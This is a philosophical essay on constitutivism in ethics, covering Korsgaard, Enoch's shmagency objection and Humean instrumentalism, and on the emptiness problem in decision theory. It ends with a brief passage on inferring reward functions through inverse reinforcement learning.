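Korsgaard (2009), in *Self-Constitution*, applies this method to action through an analogy with houses. The function of a house is to provide shelter, so it needs a roof and walls that keep the weather out. If a builder asked why his house ought to keep out the rain, we would suspect that he was not trying to build a house. Korsgaard thinks that actions also have a function, which is to make the person who performs them a unified agent, the single author of what she does. She calls this self-constitution.

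1. To act is to make yourself the cause of something.
2. To make yourself a *cause*, you must take the means to what you will. This is the hypothetical imperative.
3. For the cause to be *you*, and not just one of your desires, you must choose which desire to act on.
4. You cannot choose for a reason that applies only to the case in front of you.
5. So you must act on principles that you can will as universal laws. This is the categorical imperative.
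6. These laws must hold for all rational beings, and the reasons they contain must be reasons for everyone.
7. So you must value humanity, the capacity for rational choice, in everyone.

The steps up to the categorical imperative are formal. They concern how a person chooses and do not specify any end she must pursue. The argument adds a substantive end only when it introduces humanity as an end, and that step relies on claims about other people.

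The formal step about single cases most needs defending. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, explains that Korsgaard rules out "particularistic willing", which is acting on a reason that has no implications for any other case. Korsgaard relies on her claim that an action is a person's own only if the person takes her reasons to hold on any occasion of the same type.

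In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard derives both the hypothetical and the categorical imperative from the idea that willing is a kind of causation. Kant used this idea to connect willing an end with taking the means. Causes also operate according to laws, so a will that isn't determined by anything outside it must have its own law. Korsgaard concludes that the categorical imperative raises no special problem. Hampton had argued only that the two kinds of imperative have the same kind of authority, whereas Korsgaard claims that they have the same source. If she is right, an instrumentalist can't explain the instrumental norm in this way and then reject the categorical one.

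But he may not need to reject it. Korsgaard conceded in *The Sources of Normativity* that a free will might have various laws, in a passage Samuel Kahn quotes in *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*. Someone whose law is to act on the desire of the moment is a wanton, and someone whose law covers the whole of her own life is some sort of egoist. Only a law that covers every rational being is the moral law. By this standard, a woman who always does whatever will help her leeks also acts on a general principle, so she can satisfy the formal steps without changing her ends.

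Korsgaard clarifies this difficulty in *How We Can Be Free* by distinguishing principles that *could* be laws for everyone from those that *must* be. "Grow leeks if you enjoy it" could be a law for everyone, so people may act on it, but they don't have to. A principle is a requirement only when failing to act on it is impermissible. In her example, someone who has to say something and may not lie must tell the truth. To show that an end is required, then, we would have to show that nobody may refuse to adopt it.

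Kahn also doubts that anyone could break the formal law. In her earlier work, Korsgaard argued that a person must choose as if she were free, even if she believes that someone has programmed her, and that to choose freely is to act on a universal law. Kahn infers that if people are free, they always act on such laws, and if they are not free, they never do, through no fault of their own. Either way, the law fails Korsgaard's own test for being a norm.

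### From universal laws to valuing humanity

Kant's example of a murderer who comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is inside helps show how much the last steps add. On Korsgaard's reading, if the murderer is concealing his purpose, we could will a universal law of lying to him. But the lie still violates the requirement to treat humanity as an end, because deception is one of the most basic ways of wronging a person. Kahn points out that if this requirement forbids more than the universal law does, Korsgaard needs stronger premises to establish it.

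In her earlier work, she relied on the argument that rational choice makes its objects good, so the capacity for rational choice must be the source of their value. Kahn's reconstruction begins with the conditions under which the things we want are good. Someone must want them, they must contribute to that person's happiness, and that person must have a good will, since otherwise their happiness is not good either.

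Kahn thinks that neither part of Korsgaard's conclusion follows. Suppose he orders a pizza when he is hungry and nobody has stolen the food. His choice is rational and the pizza is good, but this does not show that his choice makes the pizza good. His choice might instead be rational because the pizza is good. And even if rational choice does confer value, only choosing *well* does so, and humanity is a power that people can also use badly. The premises do not determine what choosing well is, so a theist could accept them all and say that a good will is one that obeys God. They are even compatible with the view that Harriet Smith, in Jane Austen's *Emma*, chooses well by letting Emma Woodhouse decide for her.

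In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard tries a different argument, which begins with people doing something together. A teacher and a student who arrange to meet have to find a time that suits both, so each must treat the other's reasons as bearing on what she herself should do. If either stays away, both have failed. Korsgaard thinks this kind of deliberation involves respecting the other person's humanity.

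People can decline to do things together, but Korsgaard replies that everyone must at least interact in this way with themselves. Someone who makes a plan today depends on her later self to carry it out. Korsgaard calls the suggestion that this requires the planner to respect only her own humanity "ill-formed". She argues that who a person is depends on what that person chooses, so no one can use the boundaries of the self to decide in advance whose reasons count.

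In *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, Walden (2018) calls this argument ingenious but unsound. He first asks why a person can't talk with others and make requests of them while treating them purely strategically. Korsgaard can reply that she means real joint activity, which plausibly gives each participant some claim on the others. But then she has to show that we must share such activity with everyone. Otherwise, a person who breaks off joint deliberation whenever she would benefit from mistreating her partner would be doing nothing wrong.

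Walden also denies that an unfinished self is too indefinite to have boundaries. He imagines settlers on a prairie where nobody has marked out any plots. One man has just begun to build when his neighbour proposes that they put up a duplex. The man says he would rather work on his own house. He doesn't have a house yet, but both of them know what he means. Similarly, a person can refuse to deliberate with her neighbour because she knows well enough where she ends and he begins. This is a good reply, especially since Korsgaard herself uses building a house as a model of meeting a constitutive standard.

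The final inference is also faulty because, even if every precise boundary around the people we must respect is arbitrary, there could still be a vague one. No particular number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, yet a man with a quarter of a million hairs is not bald. Walden thinks a person's circle of interaction could be vague in the same way, with some people definitely outside it.

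He traces these problems to a conception of agency that does not mention anyone else. For Korsgaard, an agent makes a difference in the world that is their own, and a castaway could do that. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, also finds this conception too individualistic to account for morality, and treats our inability to derive determinate norms from agency as a separate problem.

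Walden instead includes other people in his account of agency from the start. He argues that a man can intend to blow up Windsor Castle only if a fully informed observer could interpret him as intending this, because something publicly available about him must connect the intention with that building rather than Buckingham Palace. Agents must therefore be interpretable by others. But Walden acknowledges that a person can be interpretable without treating her interpreters in any particular way, so he needs a further argument to show that agency requires respecting them.

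### Aims that are easier to find in everyone

Other constitutivists start from less demanding ideas about agency. J. David Velleman holds that to act is to try to make sense of yourself. Walden compares an agent, on this view, to an improvising actor who does what it would make sense for her character to do, except that the character is herself, with her actual motives and beliefs.

Velleman's argument that all agents have this aim begins from the difference between action and behaviour that desires merely cause. When a person deliberates, something must weigh her motives and add its force to one of them, and Velleman thinks that only another motive could do this. It must be one that she cannot step back from and assess, because she would have to use it in doing so. The desire to understand what she is doing seems to meet this condition. In an example from his early work, someone walking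 up Fifth Avenue suddenly realises that he doesn't know what he is doing there, and stops until he has worked it out.

This aim does not require anyone to adopt a particular end. Velleman calls his view "kinda Kantian" because he thinks the aim pushes people towards something like morality over time. We understand ourselves and each other more easily if we share values, seldom deceive one another and do not draw needless distinctions between people. Walden replies that in another culture the push might be weaker or go in a different direction. An exclusive community might be easier to understand than an open one. And if a man refrains from using a fellow passenger as a footrest only because it would make his behaviour hard to understand, he has a reason to act as if he respected her, but not to respect her. Velleman has since backed away from his claim about morality because he thinks agency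 varies too much between societies.

In *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013), Paul Katsafanas takes two aims from Nietzsche. First, a person who chooses reflectively aims to approve of her action in a way that would survive her learning more about the motives behind it. The second aim, which he calls will to power, is to meet resistance and overcome it. He argues for the second aim by claiming that human action springs from drives, and that drives seek activity rather than results. Someone who does crosswords wants to complete the grid by overcoming some difficulty. If she wanted only a completed grid, she could copy out the solution.

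If Katsafanas is right, everyone has some reason to prefer challenging pursuits and to revise values that conflict with this aim. This conclusion is more definite than anything Velleman offers, but it relies on a psychological claim that does not seem true of everything people do. The woman with the bad tooth wants it treated, and would be happy to meet no resistance. Katsafanas could say that her other drives are at work here, but he would have to show it. The aim he proposes also leaves the choice of pursuit mostly open, because a leek grower can satisfy it by moving to stonier ground. *Not a Good Fix* accordingly classes Katsafanas and Velleman as constitutivists about practical but not moral standards.

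Michael Smith tries to derive moral ends from an account of action that Humeans already accept. *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (Davis 2016) sets out his argument. On the standard account, an action is a movement caused in the right way by a belief and a desire together. Smith thinks that if we know what an agent is, we know what makes an agent a good one, just as we do with a toaster. A good agent is very able to find out what the world is like and to satisfy her final desires, the ones that do not depend on her beliefs about means.

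These two abilities can conflict. Suppose someone wants to believe that her business is thriving, whatever the evidence. To satisfy this desire reliably, she has to keep the belief even when the accounts show a loss, which makes her worse at finding out what the world is like. Smith thinks that an ideal agent would avoid the conflict by having another, stronger desire not to interfere with her own ability to form beliefs. Because she may also want to hold some belief whatever the evidence in the future, she would want to protect this ability later on and make sure that she still has it. Smith claims that an ideal version of every agent would have these desires, even if the actual agent does not, and that what our ideal versions would want gives us reasons.

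He then extends the desires to other people. An agent depends on others not to interfere with her, and they depend on her in the same way. Smith thinks that it would be arbitrary to care about her own rational capacities and not about theirs. If so, everyone has reason not to interfere with other people's use of their rational capacities, and to help them to have such capacities. (These can conflict, for instance when someone wants to take a drug that will damage her mind. Davis argues that not interfering should usually come first.)

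This would give Korsgaard's argument the rationally required ends it needs, but the extension to other people is as doubtful here as it was in *Self-Constitution*. A person's dependence on others gives her a reason to want them not to interfere with her. It does not follow that she must want not to interfere with them, particularly if they will never find out. Smith's argument therefore depends mostly on his appeal to consistency. A Humean may answer that treating the cases differently is not arbitrary, because only one of these people is her.

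### How an agent can act badly

Korsgaard argued against instrumentalists that if a person's end is whatever moves her most strongly, she can't fail to pursue it. Critics turn this objection against Korsgaard. They argue that if people are agents because they follow the principles of practical reason, then someone who doesn't follow them is not an agent, and the principles don't apply to her. Lindeman describes this as a prominent objection to constitutivism in general.

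She replies that agency comes in degrees. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, but a worse one. Likewise, a bad action is still an action, but it does a poor job of unifying the person who performs it. The reply fits Howard, who wills his survival only defectively.

It is harder to believe that wicked people always suffer from this kind of disunity. Pauer-Studer points out that people often do evil after careful thought and elaborate planning. A man who spends ten years arranging to ruin his brother may be more single-minded than most of us. Conversely, *Agency's Constitutive Normativity* uses certain disorders of agency to argue that a person can remain an agent even when her actions lack the consistency and unity Korsgaard demands.

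Korsgaard answers the case of the careful villain with an idea from Plato's *Republic*, that a soul can have a bad constitution just as a city can. Someone may govern himself by a principle of honour or prudence, follow whatever desire comes along, or serve a single obsession. On this view, the man who hates his brother has a law, but the wrong one. Pauer-Studer replies that this answer undercuts the derivation of morality. Korsgaard argued that an autonomous will has to adopt the categorical imperative because only that principle could be its law. If a person can govern himself by obsession, then an autonomous will can adopt other laws, and autonomy does not commit him to morality.

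A building needs some sort of roof to be a house at all, and a sound one to be a good house. Similarly, valuing humanity might be necessary for being an agent at all, or only for being a good agent. If it is necessary for being an agent at all, the man who ruins his brother either values humanity after all or is not an agent. If it is necessary only for being a good agent, he can be an agent without it. He then fails by a standard that applies to him, but Korsgaard has to show that valuing humanity is part of that standard. It is much easier to show that taking the means to one's ends is part of it, since someone who never took the means to anything would never act.

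Pauer-Studer's own solution is to make the categorical imperative constitutive of morality rather than agency. A chess player who once moves a pawn sideways has made a mistake, but if she keeps doing it, she has stopped playing chess. Similarly, a person can break moral rules on particular occasions and still be taking part in morality, which explains how bad action is possible. But people can decline to play chess, so the account also needs to explain why they should take part in morality. Pauer-Studer thinks that everyone has a reason to do so, because otherwise we would be at the mercy of other people's wills, and she insists that this reason is not merely instrumental. An instrumentalist will deny that, and she can no longer appeal to the nature of agency in reply.

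### Whether error has to be possible

A constitutivist could also question the demand that people be able to break a norm. Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, distinguishes two versions of this demand. The modest version requires only that something would count as violating the principle, while the strong version requires that the agent be able to violate it. Lavin doubts that we have good reason to accept the strong version and argues that it is incompatible with constitutivism.

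Kant's holy will shows why someone might share Lavin's doubt. Kant denied that "ought" applies to such a will, but he thought it was subject to the same objective laws as we are. If God keeps his promises because keeping them is good, he seems to act on a principle even though he could not break a promise. Korsgaard might answer that a principle can *guide* only someone who might have done otherwise. But a good mathematician who could not accept an obvious contradiction would be no less rational for that.

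Giving up the strong version would weaken Korsgaard's case against Hume, which used the violation condition. If human nature merely ensures that people are always moved to take the means they recognise, the modest version is still satisfied, because we can describe the failure that human nature prevents. Korsgaard could then no longer object that the instrumental principle would not be a norm for such people. She could still object to defining a person's end as whatever moves her most strongly, since that definition leaves no failure to describe. But many Humeans reject that definition anyway, as Hubin does.

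In *The Error Condition* (2019), Jeremy Fix proposes a different reading, on which error is an imperfection of action. He thinks earlier accounts implicitly treated it as a perfection, as though agents had to be good at going wrong. The ability to swim is not also an ability to flounder, although only someone trying to swim can flounder in this way. If practical reason is a capacity of this sort, a person who fails to take the means to her ends is using the capacity that makes her an agent, but badly. The norm describes what the capacity is for, so it applies to her even when she falls short of it.

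*Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities* (Fix 2026) applies the same approach to the claim that people aim at what is good when they act. The claim could be true of human action in general despite exceptions, much as cats have four legs although some have lost one. Wallace's man burning his roommate's books would be a real but atypical case of human agency. This makes better sense of him than denying that he has chosen to burn them.

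It does not, however, give him any particular end, and a Humean can use the same idea. She can say that intentions are for getting things done, so an intention is working badly when someone intends an end but neglects the means. This account of what intending is explains how the woman who missed her dental appointment could fail. To derive an end that everyone must have, a constitutivist would need to show that the capacity to act is also for something in particular, such as respecting humanity, and not just for carrying out whatever people decide to do.

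## Whether an agent needs a reason to be an agent

Even if Korsgaard, Velleman or someone else found an aim that every agent necessarily has, it would still be unclear why anyone ought to pursue it. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, is willing to grant constitutivists their account of agency, but objects that a person could accept it and still ask why she should be an agent.

Enoch imagines someone telling Korsgaard that, if being an agent requires aiming at self-constitution, they do not mind not being one. "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent", this person says in a passage quoted in Ferrero's *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009). A shmagent performs "shmactions", which are very similar to actions but lack that aim. Enoch thinks that if there is nothing to say to the shmagent, the aim of self-constitution has no authority.

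Enoch compares agency with chess. Chess players aim at checkmate, and this aim determines which moves are good. Someone who pushes the pieces around without caring about checkmate is not playing chess, but telling him so gives him no reason to start caring. Even a keen player may have good reason to ignore the aim. In an example from *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015), advancing the rook is the correct move, but the building is about to collapse, so the player should leave.

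1. The constitutive aim of an activity gives a person reasons only if she has a reason to engage in that activity.
2. Agency is an activity with a constitutive aim.
3. So this aim gives a person reasons only if she has a reason to be an agent.
4. The aim cannot supply that reason, because it gives her no reasons until she has it.
5. So either the aim has no authority, or its authority comes from a reason that does not come from the nature of agency.

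Neither result suits a constitutivist who hopes to explain where all reasons come from. Korsgaard could conclude only that people must value humanity if they have a reason to be agents, and she would need another argument to show that they have such a reason.

### Asking the question from inside

Ferrero replies that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable because of two features. By agency he means the capacity to act in the light of reasons, and to ask for and give them. First, playing chess and practising law are both ways of exercising this capacity, and so is deciding to give one of them up. Second, a person who wonders whether to go on being an agent is already doing what agents do, which is weighing reasons for and against, whereas a chess player who wonders whether to go on playing is not making a move in the game.

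Ferrero accepts that people can stop being agents, since they fall asleep and die, sometimes on purpose. But someone considering suicide is asking whether she has good enough reason for it, and if she decides on it, she will have to take the necessary means. So she is not indifferent to the standards of agency. Ferrero concludes that nobody can both be indifferent to those standards and argue against them. A truly indifferent being might happen to make the same sounds as Enoch's speaker, but it would pose no threat because it would not be making an argument.

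Enoch suggests that a person who cannot leave the game of agency might still play it half-heartedly, without accepting its aim as her own. Ferrero compares her to someone who goes through the motions of chess at gunpoint and is only pretending to play. But pretending is an intentional action, so a person who pretends to be an agent really is one. The 2019 paper *Formalism and constitutivism in Kantian practical philosophy* accepts that inescapability answers some versions of Enoch's objection, but argues that constitutivism still leaves us alienated from the moral norms it claims we must follow. This worry seems fair, since a person may be unable to get rid of an aim and still regard it as an imposition.

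It is also unclear how much of agency is inescapable. Enoch's speaker rejects self-constitution but seems to deliberate and argue like anyone else. Ferrero says that such a speaker may have a different conception of agency from Korsgaard's. He does not think this threatens constitutivism in general, because the dispute is then about what agency involves. But it does threaten Korsgaard's version, because although nobody can argue without asking for and giving reasons, a person can apparently do that without aiming at self-constitution or valuing humanity. Ferrero allows that his general concept of agency may be too thin to yield substantive norms, and that richer conceptions look more promising. But the more a conception includes, the easier it is to imagine someone who lacks part of it and can still join the argument.

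### What we cannot help doing

Enoch (2011) replies in *Shmagency Revisited* that being unable to leave a practice does not make its rules binding. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, illustrates this with a game of stealing food from children. The game has its own standards of good play and the player can't stop, but this gives him no reason to steal the food.

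Enoch also denies that it matters who raises the question. He imagines a philosopher who argues, in a philosophy paper, that nobody should write philosophy papers. She is inconsistent, but if her argument is sound, other philosophers should stop writing papers. Similarly, even if a shmagent could not coherently ask for a reason to be an agent, the lack of such a reason might still be a problem for constitutivists.

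If Ferrero's argument works, it shows that a person who asks whether to be an agent is deliberating and relying on the standards of deliberation, and that she cannot consistently claim to be indifferent to those standards. It does not show that she ought to do what they recommend. Inescapability may even make this harder to show. By the violation condition, "you ought to have this aim" could not guide anyone if nobody could lack the aim. At most, people could have a duty to pursue the aim well, and they might pursue it badly without ceasing to be agents.

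Ferrero says that the inescapability of agency leaves open whether we have reason to be agents, and that constitutivism disarms the shmagent rather than refuting him. He also describes a paradox that would arise if an agent discovered that she had reason not to be one. Any step she took to stop being an agent would be a response to that reason, and so another exercise of agency. She could comply only by ceasing to be an agent without doing anything to bring it about. Ferrero takes this to cast doubt on whether we can sensibly ask agents to justify being agents.

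But having no reason to be an agent is different from having a reason not to be one. A person with no reason either way could go on being an agent without paradox. She would still have the aim that all agents have, but Enoch would say that it had no authority over her.

### Whether constitutivists have to answer

Silverstein defends constitutivism without claiming that agency is inescapable. He says that agency is our plight only in the way that being in his office is his plight while he is there. He has to do something there to leave, such as stand up, but that does not make the office inescapable. The important question, in his view, is whether an agent or a nonagent is asking for the reason.

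Agents often ask whether to suspend or end their agency, for example by taking a nap or by jumping on a grenade to save their comrades. Silverstein thinks that the constitutive aim of agency can settle such questions, and that it keeps its authority even when the answer is to stop being an agent. Suppose that all agents necessarily aimed at pleasure. Pursuing pleasure too eagerly often spoils it, so this aim might give them reason to stop pursuing it for a while, but that reason would still come from the aim.

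According to Silverstein, a nonagent cannot have reasons for action because it cannot act for reasons. A person who wakes up in the morning becomes an agent again, but not for a reason, and it would be ludicrous to insist that he had one. Silverstein thinks that asking for a shmagent's reason to become an agent makes the same mistake.

Paakkunainen thinks a shmagent could intelligibly ask whether *agents* have any reason to be agents. A being that only thought and never acted might wonder this after reading Enoch's paper. But she argues that constitutivists don't need an answer. A hundred objects can be red because of how their surfaces reflect light, and no further red object has to explain their redness. In the same way, facts could be reasons because of the standards of agency, without any further reason to be an agent. If there were one, constitutivists would have to explain where it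 came from too.

This contradicts the first premise of Enoch's argument in the case of agency. Silverstein's account also contradicts it, because it holds that a reason for action just is a consideration suitably related to the aim of action. It remains to explain why agency creates reasons when chess does not. Velleman argued that "Why be an agent?" is incomplete until we say what would count as a correct answer, just as "How does one win?" is incomplete until we name a game. He thought that if the question is about what to choose, only the standards of agency can answer it. Paakkunainen objects that this assumes what Velleman has to prove. If someone will lose her home unless she loses a game of chess, that affects which move she should make, although the rules of chess do not mention her home.

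Paakkunainen points out that a good jewel thief deliberates well *as a jewel thief* but may ignore most of what he has reason to do. Constitutivists must show that someone who deliberates well as an agent cannot ignore their reasons in this way. She suggests that they develop a theory of agency on independent grounds and compare its verdicts with our most important judgements about what people have reason to do. A close match would probably not be a coincidence.

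The result would depend on which judgements we started from. A Kantian thinks the leek grower has reason to respect her neighbours even if doing so serves none of her ends. An instrumentalist disagrees, so the theory that best fits his judgements may be one whose only standard of agency is taking the means to one's ends.

### The same question about means

Some Humeans also defend the instrumental principle as constitutive of valuing or agency. Street thinks it is part of what it is to value anything, and Paakkunainen counts Dreier's means/ends rule as a constitutive standard of agency. Street objected that the Kantian "must" might only define the word "agent", and a Kantian could raise a similar doubt about her account of valuing.

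An instrumentalist doesn't have to explain why anyone should have ends at all, because people can give up their ends without violating the instrumental principle, just as someone who has given up chess need not protect her king. Korsgaard, however, can't let people opt out of valuing humanity this easily.

Someone who keeps the end is harder to answer. Suppose intending to keep a tooth consists partly in being disposed to take the means one thinks necessary. The woman could reply that she is happy to "shmintend" to keep hers. This state makes her brush carefully and refuse toffee, but it puts her under no pressure to make an appointment. If we say only that this is not really intending, she can ask why she should intend to keep the tooth rather than shmintend to.

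Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, raises this kind of objection against constitutivist accounts of coherence. He imagines Martians, whose desires and beliefs move them directly, without a separate state of intention. He also imagines Saturnians, who have "besires", single states that both represent a fact and aim at making it so. These creatures are intelligent and can deliberate, and they seem irrational when they have an end and neglect the means. But a theory that derives the instrumental principle from the nature of intention cannot explain why, because they have no intentions. We could give a different explanation for each kind of creature, but Leffler thinks the resulting theory would be disunified and ad hoc.

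A Humean could answer by defining ends more broadly, so that a creature has an end whenever something in its mind directs it towards a result through its beliefs about means. Martians and Saturnians would then have ends, and the principle would apply to them too.

Another of Leffler's examples is harder to deal with. He imagines creatures who follow the instrumental principle except at two in the morning on Tuesdays. They seem to have ends just as we do, so having ends cannot require taking the means every time. The Humean has to agree if she wants Howard to have an end that he fails to pursue. But if *usually* taking the means is enough for having ends, then the nature of ends does not explain what is wrong with the exceptions. She could say, as Korsgaard did about willing, that people who make exceptions have their ends only defectively, but those people could ask why they should mind that.

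One might answer that intentions are worth having because they help us coordinate our actions and govern ourselves, as Leffler notes Bratman has suggested. But in Leffler's example, a burglar will kill your family unless your attitudes are incoherent, so you would be better off with a state like intention that allows an exception. Way would reply that the threat is a state-given reason, and that such reasons have no bearing on rationality. Someone who justifies coherence by its benefits cannot give this reply, since saving your family is a much greater benefit. So the example weakens the appeal to usefulness more than it weakens Way's own view.

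How serious this is for Humeans depends on how much authority they claim for the principle. Hubin claims only that the principle identifies what people's own values recommend, so he can admit that it has no further authority over a shmagent. Schroeder can use Paakkunainen's point about the red objects and say that desires help explain people's reasons even if people have no prior reason to have desires.

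Dreier is more vulnerable to this objection, because he thinks that the means/ends rule binds people whatever they desire. His argument that nobody could have reasons without the rule resembles Ferrero's. It has an advantage over the attempts to derive richer aims, since it is much harder to imagine someone who asks for reasons but is never moved to take the means to anything. But it too shows only that anyone who asks for a reason to follow the rule must already follow it to some extent, not why she ought to follow it when she would rather not.

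Leffler suggests that constitutivists might give up the claim that these norms bind every possible agent and settle for norms that bind most human beings. That may be enough to cover the woman with the bad tooth, who has ordinary human intentions, but it would not satisfy Korsgaard, who needs ends that reason requires of everyone.

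## Whether any behaviour maximises some utility function

Korsgaard argued that if a person's end is whatever moves her most strongly, she cannot fail to pursue it. Decision theorists, who study how people should choose given their preferences and beliefs, face a similar problem. They often represent a person's ends by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes she prefers. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

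Anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. One axiom, transitivity, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The axioms do not require a preference for any particular outcome, so it seems an instrumentalist could accept them. But whether anybody can violate them depends on what counts as an outcome.

### A utility function for every policy

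A policy picks an act for each situation an agent might be in. A history is a complete record of the situations she meets and what she does in them. For any policy, we can assign utilities to histories as follows:

- U(history) = 1 if every act in it is the one the policy picks.
- U(history) = 0 otherwise.

Someone who follows the policy is certain to get a utility of 1, which is the maximum. If she departs from it even once, she gets 0. So every policy maximises the expected value of some utility function. (If a policy picks at random among several acts, we can count each of them as an act it picks.)

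The woman with the bad tooth brushes carefully, refuses toffee and stays at home on Friday. Her behaviour maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which she does all this, whether or not she loses the tooth, and 0 to every other history.

She can still fail to maximise a particular utility function. If her utility depends only on whether she keeps her tooth, she gets less by staying at home than she could have. The problem arises when we may choose the function after seeing what she does. Such a function also explains nothing, because we have to know her whole policy before we can write it down.

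John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) states a version of the instrumental principle in terms of preferences. If you prefer the result of act A to the result of act B, and you have no intrinsic preference between the acts, then it is irrational to prefer B. The woman prefers keeping her tooth to losing it, so she ought to prefer going to the dentist, unless she cares about staying at home for its own sake. If we may always suppose that she cares about this, she can never violate the principle.

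### Maurice's choices

Broome developed the problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with an example that Mamou reconstructs in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018). Maurice chooses staying at home over going to Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. If there are only three outcomes, no utility function fits these choices, because it would have to rank home higher than Rome, Rome higher than mountaineering, and mountaineering higher than home.

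Maurice replies that there are really four outcomes, because staying at home makes him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if the alternative was Rome. Let Hr be staying at home when the alternative is Rome, and Hm staying at home when it is mountaineering. His preferences are then Hr > Rome > mountaineering > Hm, and the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit them.

This defence seems reasonable. Amartya Sen gives a similar example of choices that few people would call irrational. A guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for his host. He takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but he takes the small apple over the big one out of politeness.

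But someone who chose in a circle for no reason could use the same defence. If we describe each option together with its alternative, there are six outcomes, such as "Rome when the alternative was home" and "Rome when the alternative was mountaineering". Each appears in only one of the three choices. Transitivity constrains a person only when her preferences have an outcome in common, so it no longer rules out anything she does. Mamou, following Broome, calls this the emptiness problem.

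Broome proposes two ways to avoid it. We could count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If looking like a coward is not such a difference, then Hr and Hm are the same outcome, and Maurice's preferences still run in a circle. Or we could accept that Hr and Hm are different outcomes, but say that reason requires people to be indifferent between outcomes when nothing justifies a preference. Maurice would then have to give Hr and Hm the same utility, but he ranks Rome and mountaineering between them. Broome leaves open whether looking like a coward does justify a preference. If it does, Maurice is consistent under either proposal.

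Broome calls someone a Humean if she believes that no preference is irrational by itself. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, while an extreme Humean does not. Broome thinks the moderate position is unstable, because the axioms constrain what people choose only if some preferences between finely described outcomes are irrational, which a Humean cannot accept. So a moderate Humean must either stop treating the axioms as constraints on choice or give up being a Humean.

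### Who decides what the outcomes are

Mamou defends the moderate Humean by separating the question of whether a description of a choice includes everything the agent cares about from the question of whether her preferences are consistent under that description. Decision theory addresses only the second, and can be applied only once the first is settled. Maurice may say that there are three outcomes or four, but he cannot say that both descriptions capture everything relevant. He is consistent if he cares about looking like a coward, and irrational if he does not.

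The same question arises in an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 people to one that has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. But when the first programme is described as one under which 400 people will die, and the second as one with a one-third chance that nobody will die, most people prefer the second. Psychologists usually call this inconsistent, but Mamou points out that it is inconsistent only if people care just about how many live and die, and not about how the outcomes are described.

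Even if we separate the questions, Broome's problem recurs when we decide what Maurice cares about, as Mamou partly acknowledges. If we decide this by finding a description that makes his choices consistent, he will always turn out to be consistent, so we need other evidence about what he cares about.

Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory seems at first to avoid the problem, because its recommendations do not depend on how finely we divide up the possibilities. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of staying at home is an average. If C is the proposition that Maurice looks like a coward, then

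value(home) = value(home and C) × P(C | home) + value(home and not C) × P(not C | home).

But Maurice can reply that the probabilities differ between the two offers. He is almost certain to look like a coward if he turns down the mountains and almost certain not to if he turns down Rome. The theory does not determine which propositions he may care about in this way.

Dreier, who also wants to save the moderate Humean, suggests asking Maurice about his preferences. If Maurice had not noticed that they were circular, or had noticed but did not care how staying at home compares with the particular alternative, he is irrational. If he does care, he should prefer Hr (staying at home when the only alternative is Rome) to mountaineering when he imagines the two side by side. He could never actually face this choice, because mountaineering is not available in Hr. Dreier therefore has to give up the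 idea that a person's preferences are just dispositions to choose.

Mamou objects to this test with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing but prefers Rome, though she feels homesick there if she knows she could have stayed at home. She seems as rational as Maurice, yet she has no reason to prefer Hr to mountaineering. Dreier could ask her about Rome instead, but to choose that question he would already have to know what she cared about. The objection shows that no single comparison is enough, but a Humean could still look for evidence in what people say, feel and do on other occasions.

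### Hampton on maximising utility

Hampton's *Rational Choice and the Law* makes a different criticism of the theory, in reply to the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Coleman had conceded that theorists who tell people to maximise utility, understood as the satisfaction of preferences, attribute to them an end generated by reason. Hampton replies that if Coleman is right, the demand seems to rest on some ethical norm about what is good for human beings. People could reasonably question that norm, so the theory would not be a neutral account of practical reason.

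This resembles Korsgaard's argument that maximum satisfaction is not a neutral aim. A decision theorist can answer that utility only represents what people prefer and is not itself something they pursue. That avoids attributing an extra end to anyone, but it makes the emptiness problem more pressing. If maximising utility means only that some function fits a person's choices, and we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, then telling her to maximise utility gives her no guidance.

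The axioms that concern risk raise the same difficulty. In a problem devised by Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain million dollars to an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million, with nothing otherwise. Let u(x) be the utility of x million dollars. The first preference implies that

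0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0),

and the second implies that the right-hand side is greater than the left. So no utility function defined only on amounts of money fits both preferences. But someone may say that getting nothing is worse when she could have had a million for certain. If we treat that as a separate outcome, her preferences are consistent.

An instrumentalist therefore has to explain why the agent is or isn't allowed to treat the two ways of getting nothing as different outcomes. She might sincerely expect to feel regret in one case but not the other. If so, it seems reasonable to include the regret in the outcome, and telling her to ignore it would be telling her what to care about.

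### Inferring goals from behaviour

In machine learning, the emptiness problem affects attempts to work out what people want from what they do. Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from behaviour. A reward function is much like a utility function, except that it assigns numbers to the individual states or acts in a history. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) recognised in an early paper that behaviour does not determine the reward. A constant reward fits any behaviour, because no act can be a mistake if every act earns the same.

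Real people also make mistakes, and we do not know in advance which of their acts are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore try to infer both a person's reward function, R, and her planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all her biases and errors. We can observe only the policy, p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner will always turn that reward function into that policy.

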